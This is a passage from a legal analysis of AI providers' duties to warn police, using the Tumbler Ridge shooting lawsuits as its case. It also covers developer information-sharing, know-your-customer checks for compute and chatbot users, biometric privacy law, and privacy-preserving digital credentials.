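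To win on this point, the plaintiffs must persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to warn even though no statute clearly imposed one. Their best precedent is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI can reply that it does not treat its users and, if the chats show this, that Van Rootselaar had named no victim. Causation is also hard to prove, because about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting and it is hard to know what the police would have done, although the province says that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada partly because much of the evidence about causation is there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits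 belong in Canada* (2026).

In a separate dispute over who may see the chats, OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had also asked the company in February for information about its policies and about ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, the office announced on 27 October (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Newsroom*). The investigation is primarily about whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour, rather than about the failure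 to warn.

In California, OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs in the case sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages with tactical advice on explosives and other weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how the judge dealt with OpenAI's three legal arguments:

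- *The police investigation.* The RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything.
- *British Columbia's privacy law.* The judge called OpenAI's reference to it "vague". No person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in over a month, and the provincial government opposed sealing.
- *The US Stored Communications Act.* OpenAI had not shown that this statute, which limits the disclosure of users' communications, applies to ChatGPT.

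### Could OpenAI have warned the police?

OpenAI cited two privacy laws to keep the chats sealed after the shooting, but it did not say that either law had prevented a warning in June 2025. O'Leary's letter mentions users' privacy as a general concern but attributes the decision not to warn to the company's own threshold.

The American and Canadian statutes each contain permissions that might have covered a warning:

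| Law | When a provider may disclose | Who may receive the information | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, for the content of messages | It believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | US federal, state and local agencies | Not required |
| PIPEDA, crime exception | It has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, present or imminent breach of the law | Government institutions, including the police | Not required |
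| PIPEDA, emergency exception | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Anyone who needs the information | In writing, without delay |
| British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act | Compelling circumstances affect someone's health or safety | Anyone, if disclosure is appropriate | By mail to the last known address |

The American statute is the strictest. If OpenAI's reviewers really thought that no violence was imminent, the company could not easily have claimed to believe there was an emergency. The statute's emergency exception also allows disclosure only to American agencies, so OpenAI would have had to send the chats to, say, the FBI and rely on it to alert the RCMP. The rules for account records are looser than those for messages. A provider may give a user's name and email address to anyone except an American government agency, so the statute would have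 let OpenAI give them to the RCMP directly.

It is also doubtful whether the statute covers chatbots. It mainly protects messages that a company carries or stores for its customers, such as emails. OpenAI can argue, as under wiretap law, that users are writing to the company itself, and the recipient of a message may usually show it to others. Judge Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the statute applies, so another court could still decide that it does. If the statute does not apply, providers are freer to warn the police, but users lose an important protection against disclosure to everyone else.

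The Canadian exceptions would probably have allowed OpenAI to give a warning. PIPEDA's crime exception requires reasonable grounds, but the company need not know a date or a target. The crime exception suits a report to the police better than the emergency exception, which would require the company to write to the suspect. The emergency exception is more useful for warning an intended victim. OpenAI would have had a weaker case if the chats contained only violent fiction, since describing a shooting is not usually an offence.

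No privacy statute therefore clearly barred OpenAI from warning the Canadian police, although American law may have limited how much of the conversations the company could share directly. Civil liberties groups think Canadian law already permits too much disclosure. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, for example, argues in a constitutional challenge that PIPEDA's disclosure rules violate the Charter's protection against unreasonable searches (CCLA, 2025).

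### Warnings under the GDPR

A provider could base a warning about a user in the EU on vital interests or legitimate interests. The vital interests basis covers processing necessary to protect the life of the user or another person. Under Recital 46, controllers should use it to protect another person only if no other basis clearly fits, so a provider should usually consider legitimate interests first.

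Recital 50 supports relying on legitimate interests to report crimes "in individual cases", whereas *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* concerned sharing data with the police as a general practice. A provider that sends the police one conversation after a person has read it is in a much stronger legal position than one that sends them every conversation its classifier flags.

Health data are harder to disclose lawfully. Someone who writes about killing people may also write about depression or medication, and Article 9 has a narrower vital interests exception than Article 6. It applies only if the person whose data would be disclosed is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it doesn't cover a user who could consent but would refuse. The provider can reduce the problem by leaving out the medical history and sending only the threat, the user's identity and whatever the police need to find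 the user, though sometimes the medical history is what makes the threat credible.

A regulator is unlikely to punish a company for an honest and limited warning about a possible massacre. Under the UK regulator's data sharing code, for example, organisations should share what is necessary and proportionate in an emergency. The legal risk is greater for routine reports about vague threats. Under the four grades, an emergency warning is allowed on conditions in the EU, while automatically referring all flagged users is probably forbidden unless legislation provides for it.

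### A duty to report

The United States already requires online services to report one kind of crime. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report.

The law does not require providers to look for the material. De Mello Barreto explains that this limit helps the law survive constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a statute forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude the evidence they found. One appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

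But a duty to report threats might lead some AI providers to monitor less than they do now, because a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot see what people send over WhatsApp, where encryption is the default. An AI provider could likewise avoid seeing what users send by moving its model onto their devices or adopting encrypted inference.

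The EU has a broader duty, though it may not apply to chatbots. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime has not yet happened. Article 8 bars states from imposing a general duty to monitor. ChatGPT stores users' prompts and files but also writes replies, so it is unclear how far the Act treats it as a host. If Article 18 does apply, the provider can rely on that legal obligation as its lawful basis for each report.

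#### For and against

The main argument for a reporting duty is that the decision to report should not depend on each company's private rules. A provider has commercial reasons to stay silent, because users may leave a chatbot that reports them, and it can change its reporting threshold without telling anyone. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Such a law could also protect companies from lawsuits over good-faith reports.

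However, a duty to report would have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025 only if its threshold was lower than the company's. OpenAI looked for a credible and imminent risk and concluded that there was none. To cover a case like Van Rootselaar's, legislators would have to require reports about people who have not revealed a definite plan, most of whom will never hurt anyone.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower threshold for this reason. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he warns that innocent users could face police investigations "or worse", and that the same standard would logically extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage. He would instead make companies publish their rules for escalating a case and annual figures on how often they disclose data to the authorities. If the rules proved too strict, the government could then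 develop uniform ones. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that reporting is a last resort, used only when harm is already imminent, whereas safer design could prevent some dangerous situations.

Experience with child abuse reports supports the worry about false alarms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police received 4,192 reports from the American centre in 2020 and confirmed 852, about a fifth, as abuse material. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's genitals for a doctor. Google reported him and kept his account closed even after the police cleared him. Threats are harder to judge than images. An abuse image is itself illegal, and software can match it to a known copy, but a reviewer who reads about a shooting has to decide whether the user is planning it, fearing it or writing fiction.

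A duty could also stop people from seeking help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are afraid to tell a person, and the chatbot can encourage them to see a doctor. If they expect it to call the police, they may tell nobody. Griffin Edwards (2014) looked for a similar effect in psychotherapy by comparing American states before and after they adopted laws like the *Tarasoff* rule. Homicides rose by about 5% where the law made warnings mandatory. Patients may have hidden their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a different profession, and many things affect state homicide rates, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reporting duty would save lives.

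These objections apply much less to a narrow duty than to a broad one. A law could require a report only after a trained person has read the conversation and found a credible threat to life, whether or not the user has named a date and a target. That is roughly the test OpenAI says it now applies voluntarily. Making it compulsory would bind other providers and prevent OpenAI from returning to its old rule. The law could direct suicidal users to a crisis service instead, because a visit from armed police can endanger them. Geist's annual figures would then show whether the police found the reports useful, if the police recorded what came of them.

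#### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced an online safety bill that would create a Digital Safety Act and an accompanying commission (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). A crisis protocol need not involve the police, since showing a user a helpline number is also an intervention. The bill's effect on a case like Van Rootselaar's would therefore depend on what the protocols must contain.

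British Columbia's premier had called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The province's attorney general welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The law firm Gowling WLG thought the bill was unlikely to become law before the end of 2026.

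Privacy law may change too. When Canada's privacy regulators published their findings on ChatGPT in May, the federal commissioner called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities a separate question that might lead to amendments (Narcity, *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*). The government introduced a long-awaited privacy bill in June (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

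### Warnings between developers

A banned user can open an account with another developer within minutes. To prevent this, developers could keep a shared blacklist of people they have banned for dangerous misuse and check new customers against it. American law leaves room for this, because the Stored Communications Act restricts sharing messages with other companies much more than sharing names and email addresses. Canada's PIPEDA lets one organisation disclose personal information to another without consent if this is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of the law, and asking for consent would compromise the investigation. That would cover some warnings about particular users, but probably not a standing list that every developer consults.

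The GDPR is a much greater obstacle. A blacklist entry such as "tried to build a bomb" is an accusation of an offence, so Article 10 may apply. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice held that Article 10 covers information about a criminal investigation even if no conviction follows. It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a company's own suspicions, which would make up nearly all of a blacklist for dangerous misuse.

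If Article 10 does apply, developers need an EU or national law that authorises the list. Some countries have such laws. The Netherlands lets companies share a blacklist if the data protection authority grants a licence, and Dutch banks and insurers run a fraud warning system on this basis. An employee who checks an applicant learns only whether there is a match. If there is, the institution's security department has to get the details from whoever made the entry. Entries last at most eight years. AI developers could apply for a similar licence, but it would cover only the Netherlands.

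Even if Article 10 did not apply, the list would have to pass the balancing test. One developer's mistake could lock a person out of every major model, which is a serious penalty for someone who needs these models for work. Hashing the entries would not avoid the test, because a hash that the recipient can match is still personal data. Developers would also have to tell users in advance that they might share data this way, and a developer that received an entry would usually have to inform the person concerned.

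#### Sharing without names

Developers can share a lot of information that doesn't identify anyone. One developer can tell others how a new jailbreak works, what steps a gang took to turn a model into a malware tool, or what proportion of its bans concerned biology. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A developer that wants to share a dangerous prompt can write a new one that uses the same technique but leaves out the user's words and any personal details in them.

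Technical clues need more care. A fingerprint of a malware file is rarely personal data, but an IP address or a payment account may well be, because it is useful for identifying people.

This kind of sharing works best against organised attackers, who reuse methods. It would have done little about Van Rootselaar, since another developer would have needed to know who she was. Technology companies do share identifying clues through Lantern, a child protection programme. These include the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their child safety rules, and each recipient must investigate for itself before it acts. Lantern shows that such a system can work technically, but it does not settle whether Article 10 would allow an equivalent for suspected weapon-makers.

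#### The model of Article 75

The EU has solved a similar problem for banks. Article 75 of its anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, lets banks and other regulated firms form partnerships to exchange information about risky customers, including their suspicions. Article 76 authorises these firms to process data about offences, which the GDPR would otherwise restrict. The rules apply from 10 July 2027 and impose several conditions:

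- The firms must notify their supervisors, who check the partnership's safeguards before any sharing starts and consult data protection authorities where relevant.
- The firms must complete a data protection impact assessment first.
- They may share only what is strictly necessary for checking customers and reporting suspicions, and mostly about customers who pose a higher risk.
- They must keep a record of each exchange.
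- A firm must make its own assessment before it refuses or drops a customer because of what another firm has shared.
- Firms may share conclusions that AI or other algorithms produced only if people adequately oversaw the process.

The requirement for an independent assessment is the most important one for AI developers to copy, because it keeps other companies from automatically acting on one company's false alarm. Developers would find it harder to follow than banks do, though. A bank can examine its own transactions with the customer, but a developer has no conversations to read when someone banned by another developer first applies. It could admit the user with closer monitoring or without access to the most dangerous capabilities, and make its own assessment later.

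AI developers cannot use Article 75 because it permits sharing only to help firms fulfil their existing legal duties to check customers and report suspicions, and AI developers have no comparable general duties in the EU. Legislators would have to create such duties or write a separate permission for AI. Data protection authorities would probably oppose this. During the 2023 negotiations on the banking rules, the European Data Protection Board warned that sharing on this scale could amount to mass surveillance by private companies and shut people out of financial services.

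## Identity checks: what AI and computing providers may ask of customers

A ban works only if the provider recognises the banned person when they come back. OpenAI did not recognise Jesse Van Rootselaar, who opened a second ChatGPT account after the company had closed her first. Know-your-customer checks could prevent this, but they also create collections of passport and face scans that are very useful to thieves. To comply with data minimisation, a provider first has to decide what it wants to find out.

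### Identity, attributes and linked accounts

"Identity check" can mean identifying a person, verifying a single attribute of theirs, or linking accounts that belong to the same person. Each needs different data:

| Task | Example | Least data that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a person | Tell the police who is behind an account | A name and date of birth, with evidence that they are the user's |
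| Verify an attribute | Limit a biology model to trained researchers | A yes or no from someone reliable, such as the user's employer |
| Link accounts | Keep a banned user out | A code that is the same whenever that person signs up, without a name |

A passport identifies people well but is poorly suited to the other tasks. It shows that someone is an adult, but it also discloses their name, nationality and place of birth, and it doesn't show whether they are a microbiologist. Some attributes are hard to verify without a name, though. For example, someone has to compare a customer's name with the sanctions list to establish that the customer is not under sanctions, but this could be the customer's bank rather than the AI provider.

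An identity check also reveals little about what a customer intends. If OpenAI had checked Van Rootselaar's identity when she first signed up, it would have learned her name but nothing about her plans. A check would have been more useful after the ban, when she opened the second account.

### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Most developers rent the chips they need to train a large model, so a government could ask the companies that rent them out to check who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require this. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips remotely through a cloud service.

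Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of computation, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. A cloud company can measure this without reading anything the customer stores, because it bills by the chip-hour:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per chip per second

If a customer orders 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is somewhat more than outside estimates for training GPT-4. The order also specifies how the chips are networked, which helps the cloud company distinguish training a model from running one. The company knows the number of chips, the rental period and the networking even if the customer encrypts all its code and data. But the customer's explanation of what the model is for is difficult to verify.

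A customer above the threshold would have to prove its incorporation and name its directors. The cloud provider might also collect full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers for key staff and for anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. This is a lot of personal data, but about few people, and their banks usually have it already. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. They also suggested that requiring customers to be genuine legal entities would stop a rogue AI system from renting computing power.

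Customers could evade the scheme by splitting a large job among several cloud companies. Bank customers similarly split up their cash transactions when US law made banks report those above $10,000. Cloud companies could detect split jobs by comparing customer records, but antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, and sharing the records would give more companies access to the personal data.

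A bigger problem is that the threshold measures training, and Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't cover the running of finished models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a growing share of AI capability comes from what people do with a finished model, such as giving it more computation while it works or connecting it to other software. They cite a small model that performed about as well as a larger reasoning model after researchers improved how it used the extra computation. Someone who downloads a capable model and runs it on a few rented chips would stay far below a training threshold. If a government lowered the threshold enough to catch that person, many ordinary customers would also face checks, and the scheme would lose its main privacy advantage.

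### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a much wider scope. The Department of Commerce (2024) based it on two presidential orders, one of which required it to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, sets no minimum amount of computation for these checks and covers even free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a cloud company would have to collect at least:

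- the customer's name, and the names of the owners if the customer is a company
- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The company would have to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. American customers would be exempt, but the company would have to ask everyone for enough information to determine who was American. If it could not verify a customer's identity, it could refuse the account, restrict it or monitor it more closely.

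Cloud companies would have a separate duty to report transactions in which a foreign person might train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The Commerce Department planned to define the technical threshold later.

Under the proposal, the department could also exempt a cloud company from the identity checks if it ran a good programme for detecting abuse. It would count in the company's favour if it worked with others to develop privacy-preserving ways to share and analyse data. An exempt company would still have to report training runs. The exemption would let a company monitor customers' activity more closely instead of checking their identity documents. The effect on privacy would depend on how the company did this. Detecting that an account is sending spam intrudes very little,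 but reading the customer's files could intrude more than a passport check.

The department has not finalised the rule, which AGORA lists as proposed. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions that the October 2023 order on AI, which supported the reporting of training runs, has since been repealed. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021, so the department could still finalise that part of the rule.

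Customer checks have meanwhile arrived through export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported in February that the government was imposing KYC conditions on chip exports case by case. Then, on 19 November 2026, a general rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them. It is aimed at data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's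 H100 chips. The rule therefore mostly concerns the ownership of large corporate customers and has little effect on an individual who rents one chip. (Nationality checks raise further problems under data transfer and discrimination law.)

### The clash with foreign privacy law

When critics object that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud services conflict with foreign privacy law, the usual reply is that a statute requiring the checks would resolve the conflict. European banks may demand passports because anti-money-laundering law obliges them to, and the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a lawful basis for processing personal data.

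This reply works for banks because their obligation comes from EU and national law. The Commerce Department's proposed rule is American, so it could not supply the lawful basis for checking a customer in France. This is awkward because the proposal exempts Americans and applies to foreigners, many of whom live under privacy laws that do not treat an American rule as a lawful basis.

An American cloud company would therefore have to rely on legitimate interests. Obeying the law of its home country can be such an interest, and preventing the use of its computers for attacks certainly is. The balancing test should favour checks on the few customers who buy enough computing power to train a leading model, because the personal data mostly concern company directors acting in a business role. Under the four grades, those checks are allowed on conditions. Collecting home addresses, card details and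 the time of every login from every foreigner who tries a cloud service is much harder to justify, since almost none of them could train such a model. Without an EU law to support it, that collection would probably fail the balancing test.

The EU could pass its own KYC law for computing power, but it would also have to be proportionate. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down an anti-money-laundering provision that opened registers of company owners to the general public. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a serious aim, but found that the provision intruded too far on the owners' privacy. EU law already makes banks keep identity records for five years after a customer leaves, longer than the two years in the American proposal. So a European rule with a high threshold, a fixed deletion date and restricted access would have a good chance of surviving a legal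 challenge.

### Passports and selfies for AI models

AI developers have started checking customers' identities without waiting for a law to require it. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that want to use its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone at the organisation has to submit a government ID, and OpenAI says one common reason for failure is a portrait that doesn't match the submitted selfie. In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people who do security work use its models with fewer restrictions if they verify their identity. For biology, OpenAI has preferred to vet institutions, and it said in 2025 that it would give approved customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5.

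Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents in April 2026, as Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions verification for "a few use cases", certain capabilities and routine integrity checks, but doesn't list them. An individual must show a camera a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation needs its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

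An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. As the controller, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but the page does not specify a period. Anthropic promises not to use the data for training models or for marketing. It can open the records on Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Using a vendor therefore reduces the number of copies, but it does not prevent the AI company from learning who its users are.

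One of OpenAI's API customers complained in a forum post, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, that Persona's software lets client companies retrieve a user's ID. According to the consent text quoted in the post, Persona will destroy face-scan data either once the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. The person being scanned cannot tell from the text which deadline applies.

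#### How much of this is necessary?

Keeping a banned person out is a legitimate purpose, and checking identity documents serves it better than checking email addresses, which anyone can create in a minute. But the provider mostly stops needing the document once the check is done. It could then keep a short record of the successful check and its date, and delete the images once the appeal period ends.

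To recognise the person later, the provider could store a keyed hash of the document number. Passport numbers change on renewal, so a hash of the name, date and place of birth would last longer, although it might occasionally match two people. To enforce its rule that one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, OpenAI needs to keep a record of this kind for at least that long, but it does not need to keep a photograph of the document.

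When the customer is a company, a passport check identifies the employee who manages the account. The provider learns little about the colleagues who use the model, and the vendor still has the employee's ID if they leave. A company registration number, together with control of the company's web domain and a payment from its bank account, would often be better evidence that the organisation is real. The provider could ask for passports only when these conflict, or for access to the most dangerous capabilities.

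The purpose of a check also limits who should face it. A provider may, under certain conditions, require an identity document for access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because misuse could be severe and relatively few people need the full capability. Demanding a passport from everyone who wants help with an email would probably be unlawful under the GDPR, because it would affect hundreds of millions of people, most of whom pose no risk the provider could name.

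### Face scans under the GDPR and Illinois law

A photograph of a face is usually ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data when software measures the face to recognise someone or confirm who they are, and the GDPR then treats it as special category data. In its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the European Data Protection Board considers that this includes comparing one face with one document. Matching a selfie to a passport therefore needs an exception under Article 9. Estimating someone's age from a selfie, without trying to identify them, probably does not need one.

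Explicit consent is the most realistic exception. It is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it, so a provider that relies on consent should offer another way to verify identity, such as a video call with a trained employee. Consent is especially weak when a boss tells a worker to verify the company's account, because the worker can hardly refuse. The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have added an exception for confirming a person's identity while the face data remain under that person's sole control, for instance on their own phone. The exception would not have covered a vendor that collects the selfie on its own servers.

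Illinois has the strictest American statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has achieved the original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

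If a provider scans a face once, to confirm that a passport belongs to the person holding it, it achieves its purpose within minutes. Because the deadline is "whichever comes first", keeping the scan for another three years would break the law. The provider could argue that it also needs the scan to recognise the person after a ban, but it would have to tell users about that purpose before scanning their faces.

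Illinois residents can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing that they suffered any harm, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, someone whose face a company has scanned repeatedly in the same way can recover only once. A provider that negligently used a defective consent form for 10,000 Illinois users would still risk $10 million. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about suggesting names for faces in photographs. The act exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so a bank would not face this risk for the same selfie check that exposes an AI company to it.

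Illinois allows a properly designed face check if the company gives customers notice and gets a release from them, and neither is burdensome. An AI company that hires a vendor to run the check is still at legal risk, because if it has access to the vendor's records, plaintiffs can argue that it has obtained the data too.

### Stolen identity documents

Security breaches have exposed images that users submitted for identity checks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer service vendor's systems and might have obtained photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent in to dispute Discord's decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have taken far more images, which Discord denied. Three months earlier Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men, had a breach that exposed about 72,000 images from an old storage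 system. About 13,000 of them were selfies and ID photographs that users had submitted to verify their accounts.

In the Discord case, the documents leaked from the appeals process. An appeal needs a human reviewer who can see the document, so a company that immediately deletes images from successful checks may still accumulate images of the people it rejected. If these are stolen, victims can replace a passport, at some cost, but they can't replace their face. AI developers will have the same problem, and a short deadline for deciding appeals would reduce it.

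A leak from an AI company could be even more harmful if it connected identity documents with conversations. Someone who obtained both could learn that a named person had asked about an abortion or a plan to leave a violent husband. It is therefore sensible to keep the documents with an outside vendor, provided that the vendor receives no prompts and only a random code links the two systems.

### Fines for checking too little

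European regulators have also punished AI companies for failing to check users. The clearest cases concern children and come from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. It temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and in December 2024 it published a decision fining OpenAI 15 million euros, partly for failing to check users' ages. According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), OpenAI's terms allowed people aged 13 to 17 to use ChatGPT with a parent's consent, but until 30 March 2023 the company had no system to check users' ages at registration. The Garante (2024) warned that children under 13 could receive answers unsuited to their stage of development.

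The Garante found that OpenAI had breached Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires appropriate measures to ensure compliance, and Article 25, on data protection by design. The fine also covered other violations, including an unreported data breach and inadequate privacy notices, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was for the missing age check. By then, OpenAI had arranged for another company, Yoti, to check ages with a selfie, an ID scan or a credit card. Of these, estimating age from a selfie normally requires the least information about who the person is.

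On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the reasons were entirely about jurisdiction. The Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should have handed over its unfinished case. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI should have checked ages, and the Irish authority could still take up the question.

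In April 2025, the Garante made a similar decision about Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. It fined Replika's maker, Luka, 5 million euros, according to the EDPB's *AI* (2025). Luka had declared that minors could not use the service, but until February 2023 it did not check users' ages, either at registration or later. The Garante also found that the age-check system Luka introduced afterwards was still deficient in several respects. As in OpenAI's case, the fine covered other failings too, including Luka's failure to identify a lawful basis.

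The Garante listed the data minimisation principle among the provisions Luka had breached. A service that is closed to children has no need for their data, but without an age check it collects a great deal of it. An age check can therefore support minimisation even though it requires extra data, because a small amount of information collected at registration can prevent the company from gathering far more sensitive information later.

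This reasoning is harder to apply to weapons or cyberattacks, because checks to identify dangerous users mostly protect people whose data the company does not process. The Italian cases suggest that a regulator will accept a proportionate check and may insist on one for children, but they do not establish that a company may require a passport before someone can ask about viruses.

### Proving training without giving a name

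A provider that wants to know only whether a customer is a trained biologist could ask for a digital credential that proves this and reveals nothing else. The EU is building the infrastructure for such credentials. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official identity data and can also hold certificates from universities, employers and professional bodies.

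Suppose the microbiologist in Lyon wants access to a restricted biology model. One common design works as follows:

1. The hospital confirms her training and prepares a credential with five facts: her name, date of birth, employer, biosafety training and the credential's expiry date.
2. For each fact, the hospital picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes hash = H(salt, fact), where H is a hash function. It signs the list of five hashes and sends everything to her wallet.
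3. The provider asks for proof of biosafety training. The wallet displays the request, and she approves it.
4. The wallet sends the signed list of hashes, the training fact and the salt for that fact. It also signs a fresh random message with a key stored on her phone, which shows that nobody has merely copied the credential.
5. The provider computes the hash of the fact and salt, finds it in the list and checks the hospital's signature.

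The provider now knows that the hospital vouches for the user's training. It learns nothing useful from the other four hashes, because without the salts it cannot test a guess at her name.

She is not yet anonymous, because the hashes and the signature are the same each time she uses the credential. Two providers could compare them and find that they share a user, and the hospital could identify her from them. If the hospital issued a batch of single-use credentials, the providers could no longer match her, but the hospital could still identify her. A zero-knowledge proof is stronger, because the wallet proves mathematically that it holds a validly signed credential containing the training fact, without sending the signature or the hashes. Then even a provider and a hospital that work together cannot identify her from the proof. They may still be able to identify her from her prompts, IP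 address or payment card.

The regulation supports this approach. A service that wants to use the wallet must register the data it intends to request and may not ask for more. It must also accept pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user.

#### What the credential cannot do

If no two proofs from this credential could be linked to the same person, the provider could not use it to enforce a ban, because a banned user would look the same as a first-time applicant.

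A modified design can fix part of this. The credential contains a secret number, and the wallet computes

code = F(secret, provider's name)

where F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The user gets the same code whenever she returns to that provider, so the provider can ban the code without knowing her name. She gets an unrelated code at every other provider, which prevents them from tracking her, but also from warning each other about her. The fix depends on each person having only one secret. Someone with credentials from both a hospital and a university might get two codes, and use the second after a ban on the first. A state could enforce one secret per person more easily than employers could, but the wallet regulation does not limit people to one pseudonym per service.

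The credential does not show what its holder intends either. A trained biologist can still misuse a model, and could lend an unlocked phone to someone else. If the provider later finds a credible plan for an attack, it can give the police the conversations and a code, but no name. Some designs let a trusted third party recover the name under a court order. This would help investigators, but it would also create an organisation that can identify every credential holder, and hackers and governments would want access to it.

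The largest obstacle to using digital identity wallets, for now, is that developers' rules on acceptable documents exclude digital formats. Anthropic does not accept digital or mobile IDs, and OpenAI's organisation check rejects digital copies. Developers may have good reasons to distrust a picture of a passport on a screen, but a wallet's cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a plastic card held up to a camera. Once Europeans have working wallets, providers will struggle to argue that they need to photograph passports, at least when they only want to verify an attribute.

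## Automated decisions: account bans and the right to an explanation

An identity check that keeps out dangerous users also keeps out people the provider banned by mistake. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against some of these mistakes by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and either have legal effects for someone or affect them "similarly significantly". The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition, so a provider can break the rule even if no user invokes it. The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus.

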